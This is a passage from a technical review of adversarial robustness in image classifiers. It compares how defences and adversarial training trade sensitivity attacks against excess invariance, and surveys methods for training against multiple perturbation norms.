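Two of the defended models use analysis by synthesis (ABS), which Schott and colleagues introduced. ABS has ten generative models, each trained on images of one digit, instead of a single network that maps images to labels. To classify an image, it searches each model for the drawing that best reproduces the image while remaining typical of that digit, and returns the digit whose model gives the best result. Binary ABS works the same way but first turns every pixel fully black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. Another defence uses a sparse Fourier transform and is meant to resist ℓ0 attacks. The remaining two are networks adversarially trained with PGD, one in the ℓ∞ norm and one in the ℓ2 norm.

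The table below compares their oracle accuracy on the ℓ0 invariance images with the results of Schott and colleagues' sensitivity attacks. The two papers may have used different undefended networks. The counts are inferred from the percentages, assuming 55 images.

| Model | Oracle accuracy, ℓ0 invariance images | Approximate count out of 55 | Robust accuracy, up to 12 pixels changed | Median pixels needed for a sensitivity attack |
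|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 44 | 19% | 9 |
| ABS | 58% | 32 | 78% | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 26 | 82% | 36 |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 38% | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 31 | 0% | 4 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 27%* | 15 | not tested | not tested |

An asterisk marks results outside the defence's threat model, where the changes are larger than the defence was designed to handle. For example, an ℓ0 attack can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1, while the ℓ∞ network was trained for changes of up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues don't count these results as attacks on the defence.

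The models in the first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of attack. Binary ABS is the hardest to fool with a sensitivity attack but gives the new label least often, and the opposite is true of the undefended network. One would expect this pattern from a trade-off, but the evidence comes from only three models, which differ in many other ways.

The ℓ∞ network doesn't fit the pattern. Its robust accuracy in the ℓ0 norm is 0%, lower than the undefended network's, yet it gives the new label less often than the undefended network does. It appears to have become less responsive to meaningful changes without gaining any ℓ0 robustness.

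The ABS result is surprising because Schott and colleagues designed the model to match human perception. They report that when a sensitivity attack on ABS succeeds, the altered image usually looks like something between the old digit and the new one, so the model's answer changes about where a person's might. Yet ABS missed about 23 of the 55 label changes. The two findings are compatible because they come from different images. Schott and colleagues took images on which the model had changed its answer and checked whether the change made sense to people. Tramèr and colleagues started with images on which people had changed their answer. A model can miss many of these even if its own changes of answer are sensible.

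The comparison with the undefended network needs more caution, because how harmful a defence looks depends heavily on which undefended network it is compared with. In the 2019 version, the undefended network scored 54% on the ℓ0 images, below both ABS (58%) and the ℓ∞ network (56%). By 2020 the undefended score had risen to 80%. Only some of the defences looked harmful on the 2019 figures, but all of them do on the 2020 figures.

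The 80% also excludes the unsuccessful attacks, the images where people kept the old label. A model that changed its answer on those images would be wrong, and the 80% does not measure how often the undefended network did so.

There is less evidence for ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, where the models were scored on about 21 images and each image is worth almost five percentage points. In the 2019 version, the ℓ2 network got one image right and every other model, including the undefended network, scored 0%. In the 2020 version, the undefended network scored 33%, or about seven images. Even then, it missed two thirds of the label changes, so much of the problem exists before anyone adds a defence.

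Binary ABS's design explains its score near 0% on these images. A change of 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across the 0.5 threshold, so the model never receives the change that people can see. Adversarial training may lead a network to ignore small pixel changes in a similar way. Schott and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' network had the same median resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, 0.34, as an ordinary network with a threshold in front of it.

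### Larger training budgets

Comparing different defences can't show which feature of a defence causes the harm. For stronger evidence, Tramèr and colleagues trained two series of networks with PGD, varying the budget within each series. The first series used ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The second used budgets from 0 to 15 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, as a substitute for ℓ0. They then tested each series on the corresponding invariance images.

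As the training budget grew, the networks became more robust to sensitivity attacks and more vulnerable to invariance attacks. This is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison between defences, because the networks in a series share a training method and differ in training budget, though it relies on the same small sets of images. Rauter and colleagues later found a similar drop with their own networks, from 80.0% to 57.9% on the hand-made images.

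The harm appeared even at ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1. At these budgets, a black pixel can become only a very dark grey, and training probably included no wrongly labelled digits. A smaller budget therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The excess invariance can also extend to larger perturbations than the robustness does. Protection against sensitivity attacks fades soon beyond the trained budget. In Schott and colleagues' tests, Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at 0.3, had a robust accuracy of 88% at that budget, but an attacker allowed 0.34 could fool it on half the images. Yet a network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks of 0.3.

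A network can be both too sensitive and too invariant at the same distance, because the two attacks can move an image in different directions. A sensitivity attack needs only one direction in which the network's answer changes, and it can search through all 784 pixels for it. An invariance attack moves the image towards another digit, and the network's answer can stay constant in that direction even if it is easy to change in another.

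### What the certified model's proof covers

The certified network that Tramèr and colleagues tested was trained with CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) presented in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The method calculates limits on what the network can output for any image in the norm ball.

The calculation uses interval bound propagation (IBP). Each pixel starts as an interval, from its original value minus ε to its original value plus ε. Suppose the inputs to a layer have interval midpoints μ and half-widths r. If the layer has weights W and biases b, the intervals for its outputs have

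$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that only increases can be applied to the two ends of each interval. After the last layer, the calculation gives a lower limit for the margin between the score of the original label y and the score of every other digit. If all these limits are above zero, y has the highest score everywhere in the ball, and the image is certified.

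IBP treats the intervals as independent, so it overestimates how much the scores can vary. It can therefore fail to certify an image that is robust, but it can't produce a false certificate. With ε = 0.4, Zhang and colleagues could not certify between 12.06% and 12.74% of test images for their large MNIST networks, depending on the training settings. Tramèr and colleagues cite the remaining share, about 87%, which is correctly classified and certified.

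If someone draws a different digit inside a certified ball, the certificate proves that the network will get that digit wrong.

One can use the certificate to calculate an upper limit on the network's oracle accuracy before testing it on the altered images. People gave a new label to 88% of the hand-made images at ε = 0.4. If the network is certified on 87% of the originals, then for at least 88 + 87 − 100 = 75% of the images, the true label has changed and the network provably keeps the old one, so its oracle accuracy can't be higher than 25%. For the automated images, where 37% of the labels changed, the same calculation gives a limit of 76%. This assumes that the altered images come from originals with the same certification rate as the whole test set.

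Tramèr and colleagues measured an oracle accuracy of 12% on the hand-made images and 63% (rounded to 60% in the paper's introduction) on the automated ones. A classifier that always repeated the original label would get the same scores, because the label had changed for 88% of the hand-made images and 37% of the automated ones.

Tramèr and colleagues describe this as breaking the defence, although the proof still holds. The result also changes what progress on the benchmark means. At this budget, CROWN-IBP reduced the share of uncertified images to 12.06%, from a previous best of 15.01%. On each newly certified image, the network is now guaranteed to miss any change in the true label within the budget, and the hand-made images suggest that such a change exists for most digits.

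## Does the same happen with natural images?

The same partly happens with natural images. On CIFAR-10, attacks within the usual limit on perturbation size change what people see in a few per cent of test images. Adversarial training makes networks ignore such changes on MNIST, but there is less evidence that it does so with natural images. On ImageNet, one robust network was more invariant than its ordinary counterpart over the regions that researchers measured, but another was not. Studies of ImageNet networks' internal features mostly favour the robust ones.

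### Budgets for photographs

Researchers use much smaller budgets for photographs than for MNIST. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, compared with 0.3 for MNIST. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that the trade-off was not yet apparent on tasks like ImageNet because nobody could train networks with more than negligible robustness on them.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate a misaligned norm with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 size 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They expect the same in any data set with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change. However, a common ℓ2 training budget for ImageNet is 3, far below 19, so the example does not show that current training does any harm.

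Other examples come closer to the budgets in use. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. These changes are four times and three times the usual budgets for the two data sets. A few defences are designed to be robust to changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, which are large enough for an attacker to gradually turn one class into another.

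### Attacks that fool people too

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked what people see in images attacked at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, using 300 million synthetic images, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% of attacked ones. It mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, including about 630 that it also mislabelled when they were unaltered.

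Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images, rating their confidence in each answer as low or high, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions. On average, the team members gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 did so for 44%. The team members' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's was at least 21% lower.

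Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from this that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. They assume that people would get all the other 7,371 images right, which nobody tested. The attack also doesn't explain every human error, since people mislabelled some of the originals too. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, the attack accounts for about 660 of the roughly 950 images that the average person got wrong.

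Bartoldson and colleagues separated altered labels from ordinary mistakes by counting an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The researchers call these images "deceptive" and the others, which had no clear object, "ambiguous". The counts are rough, because a majority could be just two of the three people, all of whom belonged to the team.

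The deceptive images suggest that an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 can contain images of another class. Something similar can happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues took a picture of a horse and applied the ten-step PGD attack that they use in training. The result could pass for a dog or a horse, but in training it would keep the label "horse".

Yet the deceptive images are not invariance attacks, because the network's prediction changed along with people's answers. The prediction was correct by oracle accuracy, although the benchmark counted it as an error. A search for invariance attacks would have to include the 7,371 images on which the network's prediction stayed the same, which the human study left out.

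Removing the invalid images from the benchmark raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the network and its training set. They note that this is close to the human estimate. The match is suggestive, but the people were looking at images made to fool a network, whereas the networks faced attacks designed against them.

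Robust accuracy has barely changed since then. The same network still ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under the strongest attack known against it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first because it uses the AutoAttack score.

Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary network, and the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 13.06 points below. Some of the difference comes from architecture. Across all 30 robust ImageNet networks in the comparison, the average gap is 17.88 points when measured against the best ordinary network, but 8.52 points when measured against ordinary networks of the same architecture.

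### Larger changes and human perception

With a larger budget, an attacker can often choose what people will see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, to alter ImageNet photographs of animals. They compared an ordinary version of the network with three versions adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Online workers saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog" or "crab".

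Changes of ℓ2 size 30 guided by the network trained at 3 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A change of 30 is small for these images. Spread evenly, it would alter each of the 150,528 colour values by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of the same size had almost no effect on people's answers if the ordinary network guided them or if the researchers made them by blending in a picture of the target category.

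Longer viewing did not protect people, as results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues had found a weaker effect using networks without adversarial training. Their altered images lowered human accuracy by about 10% when people had only 60 to 70 milliseconds to look, according to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023).

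Gaziv and colleagues' results show that many photographs have images of other classes nearby, but not that robust networks keep the original label for those images. The changes were ten times as large as the training budget of the network that guided them. A robust network was also more sensitive to these changes than people, who needed changes about twice as large before their answers shifted to the same extent.

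### Level Set Traversal

The automated MNIST attack does not suit most photographs. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, use the network's gradients instead. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, moves a source image, such as a goose, towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in the label "goose" high.

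Let x be the current image, x_t the target, and g the gradient of the loss for the label "goose". Moving along g changes the network's confidence fastest, while a small move at right angles to g hardly changes it. Each round therefore has four steps:

1. Find the difference between the target and the current image, Δx = x_t − x.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the gradient, and scale the rest by a step size η:

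$$\Delta x_{\perp} = \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

3. Add Δx⊥ to the image, together with a small change in the direction −g, which restores confidence lost because the loss surface is curved.
4. Stop if confidence in "goose" has fallen too far below its value for the source image. Otherwise, begin another round.

The second step removes only one direction out of 150,528, so the image can usually keep moving towards the target. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the search ended with an image that looks like a terrier but the network very confidently labels "goose". The search has no perturbation budget, so it finds the unbounded kind of invariance attack.

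Balasubramanian and colleagues compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with versions adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, each with five random targets. They measured how close each final image was to its target, rather than asking people to label it. One of their measures was LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

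They also measured how confident the network stayed between the images. They took a source and two of its final images as the corners of a triangle, blended the three in different proportions, and averaged the network's confidence in the source label over 66 blends.

| Network | LPIPS distance to target | Confidence on source image | Mean confidence on lines from source to final images | Mean confidence in triangles |
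|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The ordinary ResNet-50's confidence is high along the straight lines from the source but much lower between them, so its high-confidence region is shaped like a star with thin arms. The robust ResNet-50's confidence also stays high between the lines. Its mean confidence in the triangles is 94% of its confidence on the source, compared with 57% for the ordinary network. This supports Balasubramanian and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training makes networks less responsive, even to changes far larger than the training budget.

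The DeiT-S results do not support it. Mean confidence in the triangles is lower for the robust version, and as a share of confidence on the source it hardly changes, from 80% to 78%. Two other measures move in opposite directions with adversarial training. The share of blends whose confidence is within 0.1 of the source's falls from 67% to 43%, while the share within 0.3 rises from 73% to 76%. The experiment has only one pair of networks per architecture, and the robust versions come from two different research groups, so it can't show whether the architecture or the training method explains the difference from ResNet-50.

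High confidence in a triangle is also not always a mistake. Many of the blends show a goose overlaid with two other things, and people might disagree on how to label them.

Both robust networks are less under-sensitive than their ordinary versions when measured by distance to the target, because the search stops further from the terrier. For DeiT-S, traces of the source remain visible in the final image. But this measure also depends on sensitivity. An image that looks like a terrier and gets the label "goose" is a sensitivity attack if one starts from the terrier photograph. Adversarial training protects the area around that photograph, so the search should stop further away, however the network labels the rest of the space between the goose and the terrier.

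### Evidence from internal features

Studies of internal features give a more favourable picture of adversarial training. For example, Engstrom and colleagues had difficulty matching robust networks' logits between images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matches between internal features are common in ordinary networks.

Model metamers give similar evidence. A metamer is an artificial image that produces the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does. If the network and people ignore the same differences between images, people should recognise the same object in both. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Feather and colleagues, who found that people could not make sense of metamers from the top layers of ordinary networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier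 to recognise.

Tausani and colleagues looked for more extreme examples with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. They chose an output unit, such as the one for "cup", and a reference image that activates it. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images whose representation at an earlier stage was as different as possible from the reference's (the "stretch"), while the output unit's activity changed as little as possible (the "squeeze"). When the earlier stage was the pixels, the search mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer could change an object's pose.

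Twenty-five people then sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. They recognised images from a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 more often than images from an ordinary ResNet-50, whichever stage the researchers had stretched. The advantage shrank with depth, as images from the robust network became harder to recognise and those from the ordinary network became easier. For a network trained in the ℓ∞ norm, Tausani and colleagues measured recognition with other networks instead of people, and it stayed high or improved with depth.

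These results count against the idea that adversarial training makes every kind of invariance worse. When the "cup" unit stays active and people still see a cup, the network is ignoring a change it should ignore. But people had to choose one of the 12 categories for every image, so an error could mean that they clearly saw a different object or that they saw nothing recognisable. The method also relies on an image generator trained on natural-looking pictures, which limits the images it can find.

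Robust networks can have better features and still be more vulnerable to invariance attacks, because the label depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a goose a logit of 8 for "goose" and 1 for "terrier". After a small edit that makes people see a terrier, the logits are 4 and 3. The edit changed the logits, so a search for images with matching logits would reject this pair. But the label is still "goose", so the edit is a successful invariance attack.

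The feature studies also search without a perturbation budget. Stretch-and-Squeeze images, for example, were further from their references in pixel space than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. A network might handle such distant images sensibly and still give the same prediction after a small, meaningful edit.

### How large a class region is

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. To collect examples for "cat", they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence in "cat" exceeded 90%. They repeated this many times and calculated the spread of the results with the participation ratio:

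$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of the main directions in which they differ. If the variance is equal in 100 directions and zero in all others, d is 100. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so d can't exceed 3,072.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060, while for natural images of one class it was about 10. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats can therefore vary in almost every possible way. Across 18 networks, d fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, has the same problem. For the caption "a photo of a cat", d was 2,650 on images of CIFAR-10 size.

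Salvatore and colleagues use these results to explain sensitivity attacks. If the region of images that a network classifies as "cat" nearly fills the space of possible images, any photograph of a dog will be close to it. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose to the maximum. An oversized region also makes the network excessively invariant, since it assigns the same label to a huge variety of images. By this account, the two failures can have a common cause, and shrinking the region could reduce both.

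This is consistent with the MNIST results, because most of the images in these regions look like noise and so are not invariance attacks. A network could stop classifying millions of noise images as "cat" and still output "cat" after a small edit turns a cat into a dog. Recognisable images appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, they included deer, dogs and horses, with d between 80 and 140.

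The comparison between networks also depends on the 90% threshold. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about test images, but robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident even about images they label correctly. The threshold therefore excludes many of those images, which may explain part of the fall in d.

### Less sensitive final layers

A network's final layer alone can also make it less sensitive. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares two ways of turning an image's features, z, into a score for a class with reference vector w. The usual final layer takes their dot product, z·w. A distance-based layer uses −‖z − w‖, so the network picks the class whose reference vector is closest to z.

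In a network with many features, z is nearly at right angles to the reference vector w of most wrong classes, so the score z·w is close to zero. A small change in the features can change that score by a large proportion. The distance ‖z − w‖ is usually far from zero, so the same change alters it by a smaller proportion. This makes the distance-based layer harder to attack, but also makes similar classes harder to tell apart. When Wang gave a robust ImageNet network a plain distance-based layer, clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.5% and robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

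Wang's solution uses the ordinary layer's predictions to help set the reference vectors, then classifies by distance. On the same ImageNet network, this raised robust accuracy to 60.6% and kept clean accuracy at 78.0%. On Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because the new layer interferes with standard attacks and Wang had to design a different test.

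The trade-off that Wang describes resembles the one between sensitivity and invariance attacks, since both concern a network that responds too little to meaningful differences. But Wang measures the harm by the drop in clean accuracy, and the main experiments include no images altered so that their true label changes. Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem on MNIST, so a small drop in clean accuracy on photographs does not rule out a larger drop in accuracy under invariance attacks.

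## Does training against many kinds of perturbation help?

Training against many kinds of perturbation helps against sensitivity attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ changes keeps the original label on 6.3% of test images when the attacker may also use the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. Training against all three norms raises that share to about 44%. There is no similar reason to expect a gain against invariance attacks, because each added kind of perturbation is another set of changes that the network is trained to ignore.

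### Max, average and sampled training

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to several sets of perturbations, S₁ to Sₙ. The sets can be norm balls in different norms, or small rotations and shifts. The max objective trains on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

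The average objective trains on the worst change from every set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

If three attacks on an image produce losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the max objective uses 2.0 and the average objective uses 0.9. A network can therefore have a fairly low average loss while staying weak against one attack. The max objective is closer to the usual measure of success, union accuracy, which is the share of test images on which the network keeps the original label under every attack.

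Both objectives require running every attack on every image. A faster method, stochastic adversarial training (SAT), picks one attack at random for each batch of images. If all attacks are equally likely, the expected loss is the same as in the average objective. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) timed these methods on a small CIFAR-10 network with three norms. One pass through the training data took 151 seconds with ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, 161 with SAT, 466 with the max objective and 479 with the average.

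### Trade-offs between kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to perturbations bounded in one norm can rule out robustness to those bounded in another. In their example, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are each weakly predictive of y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η shrinks as d grows.

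An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift all the weak features so that they look like the other class, but can barely change x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ and leave the weak features alone. Consider a "+1" input after the ℓ∞ attack and a "−1" input after the ℓ1 attack. In both, x₀ now points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The two inputs follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1:

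$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y] + \Pr[f(x+r_1)=y] = 1$$

The average robust accuracy can't exceed 50%, which a classifier that always answers "+1" achieves. The rule "return the sign of x₀" may have high clean accuracy, but the ℓ1 attacker can flip its output on every input, so its union accuracy is 0%. In this example, a classifier that ignores its input therefore does better under the max objective than one that uses the best feature.

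Tramèr and Boneh also proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. They caution that the distributions in these proofs are much simpler than real data, so they also measured the trade-off on MNIST. They limited perturbations to 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, and tested 1,000 images.

| Training on MNIST | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
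| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Without a trade-off, one network could match the best specialist in each norm and reach a union accuracy of up to 71.8%. The max network reached 52.4%.

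Part of the gap comes from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples. The ℓ∞-trained network learned filters that respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so these filters start out inactive and their gradient is zero. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker could activate them by brightening a few pixels a lot, but a zero gradient doesn't indicate which pixels PGD should brighten. The networks trained on all three norms also learned filters like these. Under ℓ2 attacks, the max network's accuracy was 75.7% against PGD but 59.7% against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

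The trade-off was smaller on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1. The max network scored 91.2% on unaltered images, 65.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, 62.5% under ℓ1 attacks and 61.1% on the union. The specialists scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. An ordinary network scored 95.7% on unaltered images.

High union accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of perturbation for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

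### Later methods for several norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that running a separate attack for each norm misses stronger attacks. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation instead. At each step, it tries the best move for each norm p, projects the result back into that norm's ball, and keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss:

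$$\delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_p,\, y)$$

Here v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in norm p. On MNIST, with the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4% and a clean accuracy of 98.3%. Its accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks was 62.7%, 67.9% and 65.0%. Maini and colleagues got a union accuracy of 42.1% with the max objective and 34.9% with the average objective. On CIFAR-10, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, and the average objective (40.6%) did better than the max objective (34.9%). They found the max objective hard to tune on MNIST, where only 10% of the settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 40%.

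Croce and Hein asked whether training needs all three norms. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), samples only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. The idea comes from linear classifiers, which assign the same label to every point between two points that share a label. A linear classifier that assigns one label throughout an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball therefore assigns it throughout their convex hull, the region made up of all the points between them. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22. The largest inside their convex hull has a radius of about 0.62, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

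*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) starts from the max objective for the two norms that conflict most. It also penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for the two attacked versions of an image, but only for images the network classifies correctly under one chosen attack. Finally, it mixes in the parts of ordinary training updates that point in a similar direction to the adversarial updates.

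The table compares these methods on the same type of small network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Croce and Hein measured the times in fine-tuning runs.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
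| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | between E-AT and max |

In this comparison, MSD no longer does better than the max objective, and RAMP's lead of 0.6 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. The choice of method affects training compute more than union accuracy, and every method has lower ℓ∞ accuracy than training on ℓ∞ alone.

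Croce and Hein also found that a network robust in one norm needs little further training to become robust in several. They took a large CIFAR-10 network with 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks, and trained it with E-AT for three passes through the data. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 54.3%, but its ℓ1 accuracy rose to 58.3% and its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. Jiang and Singh started from the same network and used RAMP to reach 53.3% union accuracy and 90.6% clean accuracy.

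Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with both RAMP and E-AT, using budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1. RAMP had a higher union accuracy than E-AT (29.1% compared with 23.4%) but a lower clean accuracy (66.0% compared with 68.4%). The size of the gain in union accuracy is uncertain, because Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT on this type of transformer, in a test with fewer kinds of attack.

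Training on several norms also helps somewhat against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight such attacks, including artificial fog, snow and altered patches. The network trained with E-AT kept the original label under all eight attacks for 15.9% of images, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single norm and 8.0% for a network trained with a learned perceptual distance.

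In recent work, gains are still modest, and training against some attacks can still reduce robustness to others. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) routes each image to one of several specialised sets of parameters within a network. Compared with the best earlier method tested, this raised union accuracy by 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) considers 21 attacks, including blur, fog and changes of texture. Briefly training an ℓ∞-robust network on most of the non-norm attacks tended to reduce its robustness to norm-bounded attacks, while training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most of the others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes a benchmark with nine attacks at 20 strengths, on which the worst-case accuracy of the 16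 tested models was below random guessing.

### Adding attacks over time

A developer may not know every attack when training begins. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, train a network against one attack and then fine-tune it as new ones appear. Fine-tuning on a new attack alone can make the network less robust to earlier ones. When they fine-tuned an ℓ2-robust CIFAR-10 network on StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

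To reduce this loss, they add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits, h:

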